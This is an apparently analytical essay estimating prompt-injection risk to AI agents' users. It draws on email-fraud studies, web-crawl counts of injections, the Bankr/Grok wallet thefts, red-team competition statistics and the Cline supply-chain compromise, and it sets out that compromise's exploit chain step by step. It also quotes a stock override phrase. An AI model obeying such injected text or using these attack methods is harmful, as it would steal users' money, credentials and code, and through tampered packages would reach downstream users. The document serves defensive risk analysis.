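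But the study could hardly have detected a targeted attack. It covered consumer accounts and had no data on occupations. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 50 users, and tracked only campaigns that reached at least 50 users in a week. They could not follow individuals from week to week, so they could not tell whether the same people were attacked repeatedly. They counted an email as phishing only if it contained a link that Google had identified as malicious, so they would have missed an email without a link that asked a finance director to change a supplier's bank details.

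### Who receives fraudulent requests for money

Business email compromise is a fraud in which an attacker emails someone while pretending to be their colleague or manager. The attacker might first ask whether the recipient is free to help with something urgent, then request a bank transfer once the recipient replies. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for these emails built at the security company Barracuda, and cites an FBI estimate that US organisations lost $2.7 billion to the fraud in 2018.

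In a random sample of 3,000 such emails, 46.9% asked for a transfer and 12.2% were meant to start a conversation, which usually led to a transfer request. Another 40.1% asked the recipient to click a link, and 0.8% asked for personal information. About 60% contained no link, so the Gmail study would not have counted them as phishing.

Cidon and colleagues also sampled attacks on 50 randomly chosen companies and recorded the roles of the email recipients and of the people the attackers impersonated.

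| Role | Share of recipients | Share of people impersonated |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 2.2% | 42.9% |
| Chief financial officer | 16.9% | 2.2% |
| Other top executives | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Finance and HR staff | 16.9% | 2.2% |
| Everyone else | 53.7% | 48.1% |

Attackers often impersonate chief executives but seldom write to them. They often write to other top executives but seldom impersonate them, and this pattern is clearest for the chief financial officer (CFO). This makes sense if attackers want to impersonate someone whose instructions people follow and write to someone who can pay.

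The many emails sent in a chief executive's name are poor evidence that attackers would try to hijack her agent, because a fraudster can put her name on a free email account without access to her mailbox. Her agent would be a better tool, since it could write from her real address, and Barracuda's detector works partly by checking whether an address matches the sender's name. But many fraudsters have little reason to hijack an agent while a free account works well enough.

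More than half of the recipients held none of the sensitive positions in the table. Cidon and colleagues conclude that protecting only the sensitive departments isn't enough, which is right if the aim is to stop most of the attacks. But the table gives shares of attacks, not the risk to each person. A company usually has only one CFO, so a CFO can face a higher risk than most employees even if CFOs receive a small share of the attacks.

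The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of a CFO's risk. Its main dataset covered 2.5 billion messages in 2 million mailboxes over a year. Fewer than one message in 50,000 was an attack of this kind, or at most one attack a year for every 40 mailboxes. A company with 1,000 mailboxes would receive at most 25 attacks a year. If its CFO received 16.9% of them, she would get at most about four, 169 times the average for a mailbox. In a company with 100 mailboxes, the same share would be about 17 times the average. The share probably falls in very large companies, where more people can approve payments, so these ratios are only a guide.

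The ratio of 169 is close to the invented example's 200, but the number of attacks is far smaller. If prompt injection followed the same pattern as this fraud, the example's 1,000 privileged users would each face about 4.2 attempts a year instead of 200, and everyone else would face about one every 48 years. With the example's other figures unchanged, the mean loss would be about $10.50 per user instead of $317.52.

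Multiplying the two averages would give only about $0.09, which would be wrong by a factor of about 120 even with far fewer attacks.

Prompt injection might not follow this pattern. The data are at least seven years old, come from one company's customers, and include only attacks that Barracuda could recognise. Still, email fraud aimed at finance staff needs little change to work as prompt injection. If an agent reads the CFO's mail and can make payments, an email that says "please pay the attached invoice today" could mislead it without any hidden text, because the email is already a third party's instruction sent to the right inbox. Fraudsters who have never heard of prompt injection could start hijacking agents because their usual victims have begun using them.

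### Injections on public web pages

The largest count of injections in use comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They found another 3,312 by searching for phrases typical of injections in Censys and Shodan, which catalogue machines connected to the internet.

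Almost none of these 15,387 injections look like attempts to rob a chosen person. Just 54 templates, or standard wordings, account for 95% of them, and the most common one tells the model to return random numbers. The researchers sorted the injections by aim, sometimes giving one injection more than one label:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the software or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
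| Stop the software from copying or reusing content | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract confidential information | 13 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to extract information were aimed only at the developer's standing instructions to the model. Website operators wrote 78% of all the injections, often to keep automated visitors from copying their pages. They also tend to leave the text in place. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% had an injection in that copy.

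The search could not have found much targeted injection, so these results don't show that it is very rare. The researchers started with 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches. They found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task, partly because so many of the phrases they searched for do that. Searching for known phrases may also make injections look more uniform than they are.

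The hidden paragraph in the head of strategy's conference invitation reads like a real organiser's request, so it would probably not have matched any of the search phrases. The search would have missed the invitation even if it had contained one, because Common Crawl collects public web pages, not private mailboxes, private code repositories or documents that require a login. A website can also show an injection only to a particular company's agent and give the archive's crawler a harmless page.

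The researchers acknowledge most of these gaps and call their count a lower bound. Their search would have found almost no targeted injections whether such attacks were common or rare, so developers can't use it to decide how many attempts to assume against their most exposed users. It does show that many people already write untargeted injections. The paper also cites a Google analysis of Common Crawl data, which found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

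Other security researchers have found injections with more harmful aims than random numbers. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers injections on live websites. According to a summary of it, the injections' aims include unauthorised payments, better search rankings for malicious sites, and getting advertisements past AI reviewers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* notes that neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks estimated how common injections are across the public web.

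### Asking many agents for a few dollars

The payment websites that Zscaler found suggest how an attacker might make money from agents without choosing rich victims. One site posed as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2, and its operators filled the page with keywords to rank it high in search results. A developer's agent that looked up the library while trying to fix a bug would read hidden text claiming that the bug came from a missing licence. The agent could buy the licence for $3 by card or for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake licence key.

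Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each connected to a similar website. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low prices, from $1 to $5, might be deliberate, because small payments attract little suspicion and fit within agents' typical spending limits.

Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse the web and make payments, using 26 different models in turn. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money and had no spending limit. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks it may have come from earlier frauds. Neither the test nor the wallet shows that any real user's agent paid.

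At $3 each, an attacker would need about 67,000 payments to make $200,000, so these sites only make sense as an attempt to reach many agents. But the low price doesn't rule out a preference for some victims, because a rich user's agent may also have a spending limit, and a small request would stay under it.

The attackers selected a group through their bait. Only people who work with Python are likely to look up a Python library. Another site that Zscaler found imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told models to rank it first in searches for DeBank. Anyone whose agent searches for DeBank probably owns cryptocurrency. The attackers could therefore reach cryptocurrency holders without identifying them, at almost no extra cost per victim. Developers should not assume that an attack reaches all their users equally just because it does not single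 out individuals.

The fake DeBank site was less convincing than the fake library. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also gave them the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the real address was missing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when Zscaler showed it nothing else.

### Two thefts involving Bankr

In May 2026, attackers twice took money from wallets run by Bankr, a trading assistant that people instruct in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with its bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok.

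On 4 May, Bankr's bot reported sending 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from public posts. The wallet held a Bankr membership token that apparently gave it wider transfer powers. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send the DRB. The bot treated this reply as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the bot had ignored everything Grok wrote to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developer said the latest rewrite omitted this protection.

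Accounts of the theft differ. CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, TodayOnChain at about $174,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. Bankr's developer said the attacker had returned 80% of the money. TodayOnChain reports that a group called the DRB Task Force disputed this, saying the attacker offered to return money only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details.

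Sources also disagree about how the membership token got into Grok's wallet, which matters for a safety case. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker noticed the token there, but according to the AI Incident Database, the attacker reportedly put it there. If the attacker did put it there, they increased the target's privilege before attacking it. A developer that grouped users by their permissions once a month could miss such a change.

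Either way, the attacker almost certainly chose this wallet, because the attack relied on Grok answering strangers in public and on the wallet's unusual permissions. The wallet also met Herley's conditions of visible and extractable value, since its balance was on a public ledger and the attacker could sell the tokens quickly. The theft shows that an attacker will prepare an injection for one valuable target, but because the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account, it doesn't show that anyone has looked for rich people who use agents.

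Reports of the second theft are much less clear. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets, and it promised to repay the losses. The Merkle (2026) calls these internal wallets and estimates the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says the wallets belonged to users, some of whom reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that nobody has confirmed the total. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts the victims' losses at $150,000. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000.

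This theft may not have been a prompt injection. Yu Xian said the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, but his post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's bot as the source. A chatbot's explanation of a theft from its users is weak evidence. Bankr also raised the possibility of malware and told victims to create new wallets on a clean device, which is sensible advice if an attacker may have copied the keys to the old ones. The Merkle says the attacker used messages in formats such as Morse code, but it cites no source and may have confused the two thefts.

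One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost ether from a wallet connected to one of his projects. He said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. His loss doesn't show that the attacker targeted him specifically, and none of these reports explains how the attacker chose the 14 wallets.

If someone did lose $150,000 from one wallet and the total loss was close to The Merkle's figure of $170,000, that wallet accounted for nearly nine-tenths of it. But an attacker who emptied every wallet within reach could produce the same result, because some people keep far more in their wallets than others. A developer therefore can't work out whom attackers preferred from the size of each loss alone.

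### From attacks on people to attacks on their agents

Attackers have long chosen executives and other prominent people for spear-phishing, as in the Star Blizzard campaigns. The evidence that they would choose the same people for prompt injection is less direct. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that such an attack could work. Their exploit, EchoLeak, used a single email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files, leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. This is close to what happened to the head of strategy. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that companies were using the product, not that the exploit had a real victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

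An executive's agent can also expose secrets without any attacker. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reports that an agent revealed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending to his colleagues in October, apparently because several agents shared one cloud computer. The leak supports the claim that executives have a lot to lose from a faulty agent, but it was not an attack and does not belong in an estimate of how many attempts executives face.

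The evidence from email is stronger for finance staff than for any other group, because fraudsters' requests already reach people who can pay. Barracuda's invoice email with hidden text about new payment details shows how this fraud could be adapted to target an AI agent, but not how often attackers try it or how often it succeeds. A developer could reasonably use email fraud as a starting estimate of finance staff's exposure, then replace that estimate as soon as it has its own counts.

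Prompt injection has most clearly caused financial loss in cryptocurrency. The theft from Grok's wallet was prepared for one target, while the fake DeBank site was aimed at anyone interested in cryptocurrency. The risk that an attacker will pick out a wealthy individual and write an injection for that person's agent is still an inference from these cases, but not a large one, because attackers can see on the ledger which wallets are worth attacking.

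The fake library Zscaler reported was aimed at developers, but the attackers were after $3 rather than the developers' code. Incidents in software development are better evidence of whether attackers target developers' agents to reach other people's machines.

Much of this uncertainty comes from observing attacks from outside. An agent's developer knows what access each user has granted, so it can count the injection attempts it detects against each group and divide by the number of users in that group. This would give the rate per user that the email studies lack. The developer would still undercount the best-prepared attacks, which are the hardest to detect. Executives may face more of these attacks, so a low count for them would be weaker evidence of safety than the same count for users who have granted little access.

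## What repeated and well-prepared attempts achieve

An agent that resists 99.5% of injection attempts may not protect a user whom an attacker targets repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Attackers can learn from their failures, but they can also get caught, and some tasks may be very hard to hijack however many times they try. Tests that attack the same model repeatedly give some idea of the combined effect.

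### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario placed an agent partway through a task, such as checking email or fixing a bug, and participants wrote text for it to read next. They succeeded 8,648 times, which usually required making the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing the attack in its final answer.

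Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37.

Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of effective attacks as the competition went on. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words of a working attack and succeed again in the same scenario. The trend therefore doesn't mean that attacks would eventually have succeeded in every scenario.

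The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes, which suggests that they were more persistent than everyone else but not much more likely to succeed on any given attempt. Skill mattered more for finding attacks that worked widely. The researchers identified five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. The most reusable template worked against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, counting those in the pilot round.

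Forty-four attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model, also succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which agent a target uses would therefore do best to practise on the most robust one available.

### What the participants knew

Dziemian and colleagues' upper bound assumes an attacker who can see the agent's conversation and knows the target action. Someone who plants text on a public web page has neither advantage. An attacker who has researched the head of strategy comes closer, because he knows about the negotiations, can guess that she asks her agent to sort her mail, and can buy the same agent to see which tools it has. But he still can't see the rest of her mailbox or the names of her files.

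The competition's organisers also made attacks easier by asking developers to turn off the filters that normally surround their models and by running most of the models without extended reasoning. In a later test on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

Other features of the study could make the rates understate what a determined attacker would achieve. Participants had only one turn, so they couldn't send a second message that built on the agent's response to the first. The average also includes attempts by people with little experience. The most robust models took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time, but many of these attempts didn't count as successes because the agent's answer revealed the attack. An attacker who wants an irreversible Bitcoin payment may not need to hide it from the victim afterwards.

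### Some scenarios fail much more easily than others

The simple calculation for repeated attempts assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a 0.5% success rate means about 60 successes. If those successes had been spread at random across 37 scenarios, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 13 did. Participants may have concentrated on certain scenarios, but some scenarios were probably also much harder to attack.

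Suppose, for illustration, that only those 13 scenarios can fail, they are equally vulnerable, and participants spread their attempts evenly. Each attempt in a vulnerable scenario would then have a 1.4% chance of success.

| Attempts on one user | If every scenario has a 0.5% rate | If 13 of 37 can fail: average user | If 13 of 37 can fail: user in a vulnerable scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
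| 10 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 26.8% | 76.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 35.1% | Almost 100% |

The average user is safer than the simple calculation suggests, because repeated attempts gain the attacker nothing in the other 24 scenarios. But a user in one of the 13 is in much more danger. An average over scenarios can therefore hide the people at greatest risk, just as an average over users can.

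A targeted attacker may also be able to choose which task to attack. If an executive's agent handled five of the 37 tasks, picked at random, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one was vulnerable. The attacker could then concentrate on that task, much as Florêncio and Herley's attacker looks for one person's weakest link.

### Developers' figures for repeated attempts

In published results for successive Claude models, repeated attacks also succeed less often than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance as the first. The last column of the table shows that predicted rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of particularly strong attacks. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt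 Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from another Gray Swan test.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
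| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The gap grows with the number of attempts, probably because attacks succeed early in the easiest cases, leaving the harder ones. In the Opus 4.5 test, the first ten attempts all failed in 66.4% of cases. The average chance of success per attempt in those remaining cases was about 0.65%, compared with 4.7% at the start.

Even so, another 90 attempts broke 44% of the cases that had survived the first ten. The independence formula therefore overestimates the risk in these tests, but the single-attempt rate would greatly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker. Safeguards reduced Opus 4.6's failure rate within 200 attempts only moderately, from 78.6% to 57.1%.

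Some published success rates count individual attacks, even when the attacker made repeated attempts. Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment when it tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, and improved safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 1.4%. If the attacks were independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 76% of environments. If all the successes fell in a few environments where every attack succeeded, the figure would be only about 1.4%. A targeted user needs to know the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded, which can't be calculated from the share of attacks that succeeded.

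### Practising on another copy

An attacker can test attacks on their own copy of the agent, then use only the best one against the victim's agent.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on the same model, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 200 practice attempts on average to find one that works. If that attack then worked half the time, a single email to the victim would be more likely to succeed than a batch of 100 untested ones.

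That is close to a best case for the attacker, because the researchers reran each attack in the same conversation it was written for. A real victim's conversation would differ from the one the attacker practiced on. How much this matters depends on how well attacks work on tasks the attacker hasn't seen.

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes attacks on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated workplace. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workplace tasks to develop attacks specifically for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments,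 so an attacker may not need to know many details of the victim's setup.

CAISI also measured attack success separately for five actions. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by action. Attackers could often make the agent download and run a malicious program, which can give them control of the user's computer. They succeeded much less often at stealing a large amount of the user's data. The average gives both actions the same weight as sending a harmless email to a stranger, another of the five. A company that wants to protect its merger plans needs the data theft rate, and even a low rate may be an unacceptable risk.

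With 25 attempts at each action, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some combinations of task and attack must have been much harder than others, as in the later tests on Claude. CAISI's percentages are out of date because today's leading models resist known attacks much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but its evidence that tests with old attacks can badly underestimate the danger from new ones is still relevant.

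A more recent example comes from Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and none of the 720 succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then prepared a targeted attack that worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack created an obstacle, and the agent ran his code while trying to work around it, even though the attack never told the agent to do anything harmful.

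If the 720 attempts had been independent, they would have supported 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 0.42%, but only for attacks like the ones the testers tried. The same limit applies to the 1,500 failed attempts in the invented safety case for finance staff.

### Getting caught

Persistence is riskier for an attacker when failures can expose him. Competition participants could fail thousands of times without losing access, while someone who sends 100 strange emails to a finance director may attract her company's attention.

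Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker permanently. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts he plans. If practice has raised his success rate to 50% per attempt, his chance of eventually succeeding is about 95%. Detection is therefore much more effective against repeated guessing than against a well-practiced attack.

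These figures apply only if the block holds. An attacker can return with a new email address, or switch to shared documents, and the company may not realise it is the same person. The developer may be more likely to notice, because it can look for similar text across all its users. It might also detect the practice attempts, unless the attacker practises on an open model on his own computer. Such models tend to be less robust, though, and in the competition, attacks on weak models seldom worked on the strongest ones.

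### The newest models

The best recent models resist repeated attempts far better than most. In the July 2026 results that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. However, it warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

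Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker, which it says it funds independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model, failed 94.3% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable with the July figures because the models and attacks may differ.

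OpenAI's figures are harder to apply to a targeted user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that OpenAI published in October. If this means that 2.87% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts could be about 3% if the defense fails on the same few cases every time, or about 35% if attempts are independent. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 96.3% robustness against known attacks, according to VentureBeat, but attackers in the Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time.

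Results also depend heavily on how well the attacker adapts. VentureBeat reports that an attacker that adjusted to the agent's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards were applied. On the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 0.5% of the time. Opus 5 then had no failures in the 129 browser scenarios, so developers can sometimes remove a weakness of this size within one release. But that result doesn't guarantee protection against someone who invents a different kind of attack, as Rehberger did.

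Tests built around business tasks may come closer to what privileged users face. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure. PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but it sells security and so has an interest in finding weaknesses.

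Even the best of these figures leave it very uncertain whether any of the 200 attempts that each privileged user faced in the invented example would succeed. If Opus 5's chance of failure stayed at 0.2% on every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 33%. If nothing worked after the first 15 attempts, that chance would stay at 2%. With $500,000 at stake, the expected loss would be between $10,000 and $165,000, and an attacker who practised first could raise it. Extending the test to 200 attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, would narrow that range. The developer could then rerun the most successful attacks on fresh tasks to estimate how often a single email from a well-prepared attacker would succeed.

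## Developers' agents and harm that spreads beyond the user

The invented example assumes that a privileged user bears the whole $500,000 loss. If the user is a developer whose agent can change or publish software, most of the loss may fall on people who have never used the agent. A single injection against one project's agent probably led to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered package in February 2026.

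### From one agent to everyone who installs the software

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue" or propose a change by opening a "pull request". GitHub Actions can run a project's automated jobs, called workflows, whenever someone opens an issue or at a set time each night. The project publishes finished versions to a registry such as npm, and other people's computers download them, often automatically.

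If a hijacked agent can write to the project's code, it can add a backdoor that reaches users in the next release unless a reviewer notices. If it can read a publishing token, a key that the registry accepts as proof of identity, the attacker can steal the token and publish a malicious version without changing the project's code. An agent with neither kind of access may still run on the automated system that builds the releases, and the attacker may be able to get from the agent's job to the build job.

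### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used a different agent, Claude, to read and answer new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the workflow and that Claude could run shell commands. The workflow had permission to read the project's code and write on issues, but not to change the code.

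The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing tokens:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper program before it continues.
2. Claude installs the program, which runs the attacker's code inside the workflow.
3. The code fills the project's cache, a store of files that all its workflows share, so that GitHub deletes the genuine files. It then puts altered ones in their place.
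4. The nightly release workflow loads the altered files, which send the publishing tokens to the attacker.

Khan tested the injection only on a copy of the project, where it worked every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust in the public competition. Installing a package is a normal step for a coding agent, which may be why the request didn't look suspicious.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published it on 9 February. By then someone else had probably used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found in public GitHub records that an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first "i", had opened an issue with a title very similar to Khan's on 28 January. Khan's test copy had been public, so the attacker could have taken the wording from there.

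Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' permission. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and says the rest of the package was unchanged. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once.

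This was a real attack, although Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. The same account had tried a different technique on a test project at the software company New Relic the day before. The issue and the stolen token are probably linked. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, and he found that nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February had failed in a way that looked like cache tampering. Bargury is highly confident that the same person published the package, but Khan only presumes so.

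The damage could have been much worse, because Cline's nightly workflow also held tokens that could publish both the main and nightly versions of its code editor extension. Cline replaced the tokens on 9 February, but an attacker who had stolen them in January could have sent malware to everyone whose extension updated automatically.

### Flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed similar attacks on three companies' tools. The table is based on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

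| Tool | Where the researchers put the instructions | What the agent did | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Ran commands and posted credentials as a security finding | Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Revealed a full API key, which gives access to a paid service | Google added warnings to the model's instructions |
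| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Got past a filter on credentials and a network firewall | GitHub called it a known limitation of the design |

These were demonstrations, so they harmed no downstream users. The first two attacks needed no action from the project's maintainers. The Copilot attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent, but the maintainer could easily do so without seeing the hidden comment. Guan said Anthropic's fix left the agent with more tools than a security review needs, and that a rewritten version of the attack would still work in principle.

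All three companies paid the researchers, but none published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Maintainers still running an old version had no warning, and neither did the people who installed their software.

Two larger studies suggest that such flaws are common. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for hijackable workflows, then writes and refines an attack on each one. It found 4,174 such workflows on GitHub, some of them in very popular projects. In one of Google's workflows, the prompt labelled the stranger's comment as untrusted, and the agent could run only a few commands, such as one for displaying files. The attack still used permitted commands to read credentials from the memory of the agent's own process. The 4,174 workflows are possible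 targets, since the researchers ran their attacks on private copies with fake credentials.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws by hand. An attacker could run commands or tools in 62% of these cases and change something on GitHub in 79%, though the latter includes harmless changes such as mislabeling an issue. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman reports the same pattern at no fewer than five Fortune 500 companies.

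### Malware that needs no injection

Some attacks on people who use coding agents don't involve prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered extension that was available to users of the Cursor code editor for about 11 hours on 29 October and affected at most 5,000 of them. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before any model processed any input.

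Other attackers have put their commands in settings files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that the Miasma worm used files that editors and coding tools run automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs a package. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware that would steal credentials when people opened the code in tools such as Claude Code.

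A model that resisted every injection would not have prevented any of these incidents. They show that attackers want access to developers' machines, but counting them as injections would overstate how often injections happen.

An AGENTS.md file found on one company's computer does belong in that count. Coding agents read such files for instructions, and this one told OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Security software blocked the attempt. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that when the researchers who found the file tested it, Codex ran the malware more than 90% of the time. The attack would have harmed the computer's owner first, but if the owner also published software, the attacker might then have reached the users of that software.

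### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

Claude's GitHub workflow tool normally responds only to people with permission to change the project. CyberScoop reports the same default for Codex. Cline's maintainers turned this restriction off so that Claude could answer issues from strangers. The maintainers may have been willing to take the risk, but the people who downloaded the tampered package had no say in it.

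This weakens the case for optional protection, because the earlier comparison between a strict mode for some users and limits for everyone counted only the users' own losses. A volunteer maintainer may have little to lose herself and want help with hundreds of issues, so leaving the strict mode off could be sensible for her but very bad for the people who install her software. HSE tolerates a tenth as much risk for the public as for workers, and downstream users are more like the public because they don't choose the agent's settings and most don't know the project uses an agent.

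Defaults also seem to work better than leaving protection to each project. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach a sensitive action. A restriction built into the AI tool blocked the attack in 335 of them, and a restriction the project had added was effective in only 56, with some workflows having both. But only 21 of the 1,033 AI tools they examined let a project restrict who could trigger the agent.

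Measuring losses per account also misses most of the harm. If *L*ᵤ is the user's own loss, *m* is the number of people who install the bad version, and *h* is the average harm to each of them, the total loss from a compromise is

*L* = *L*ᵤ + *m* × *h*.

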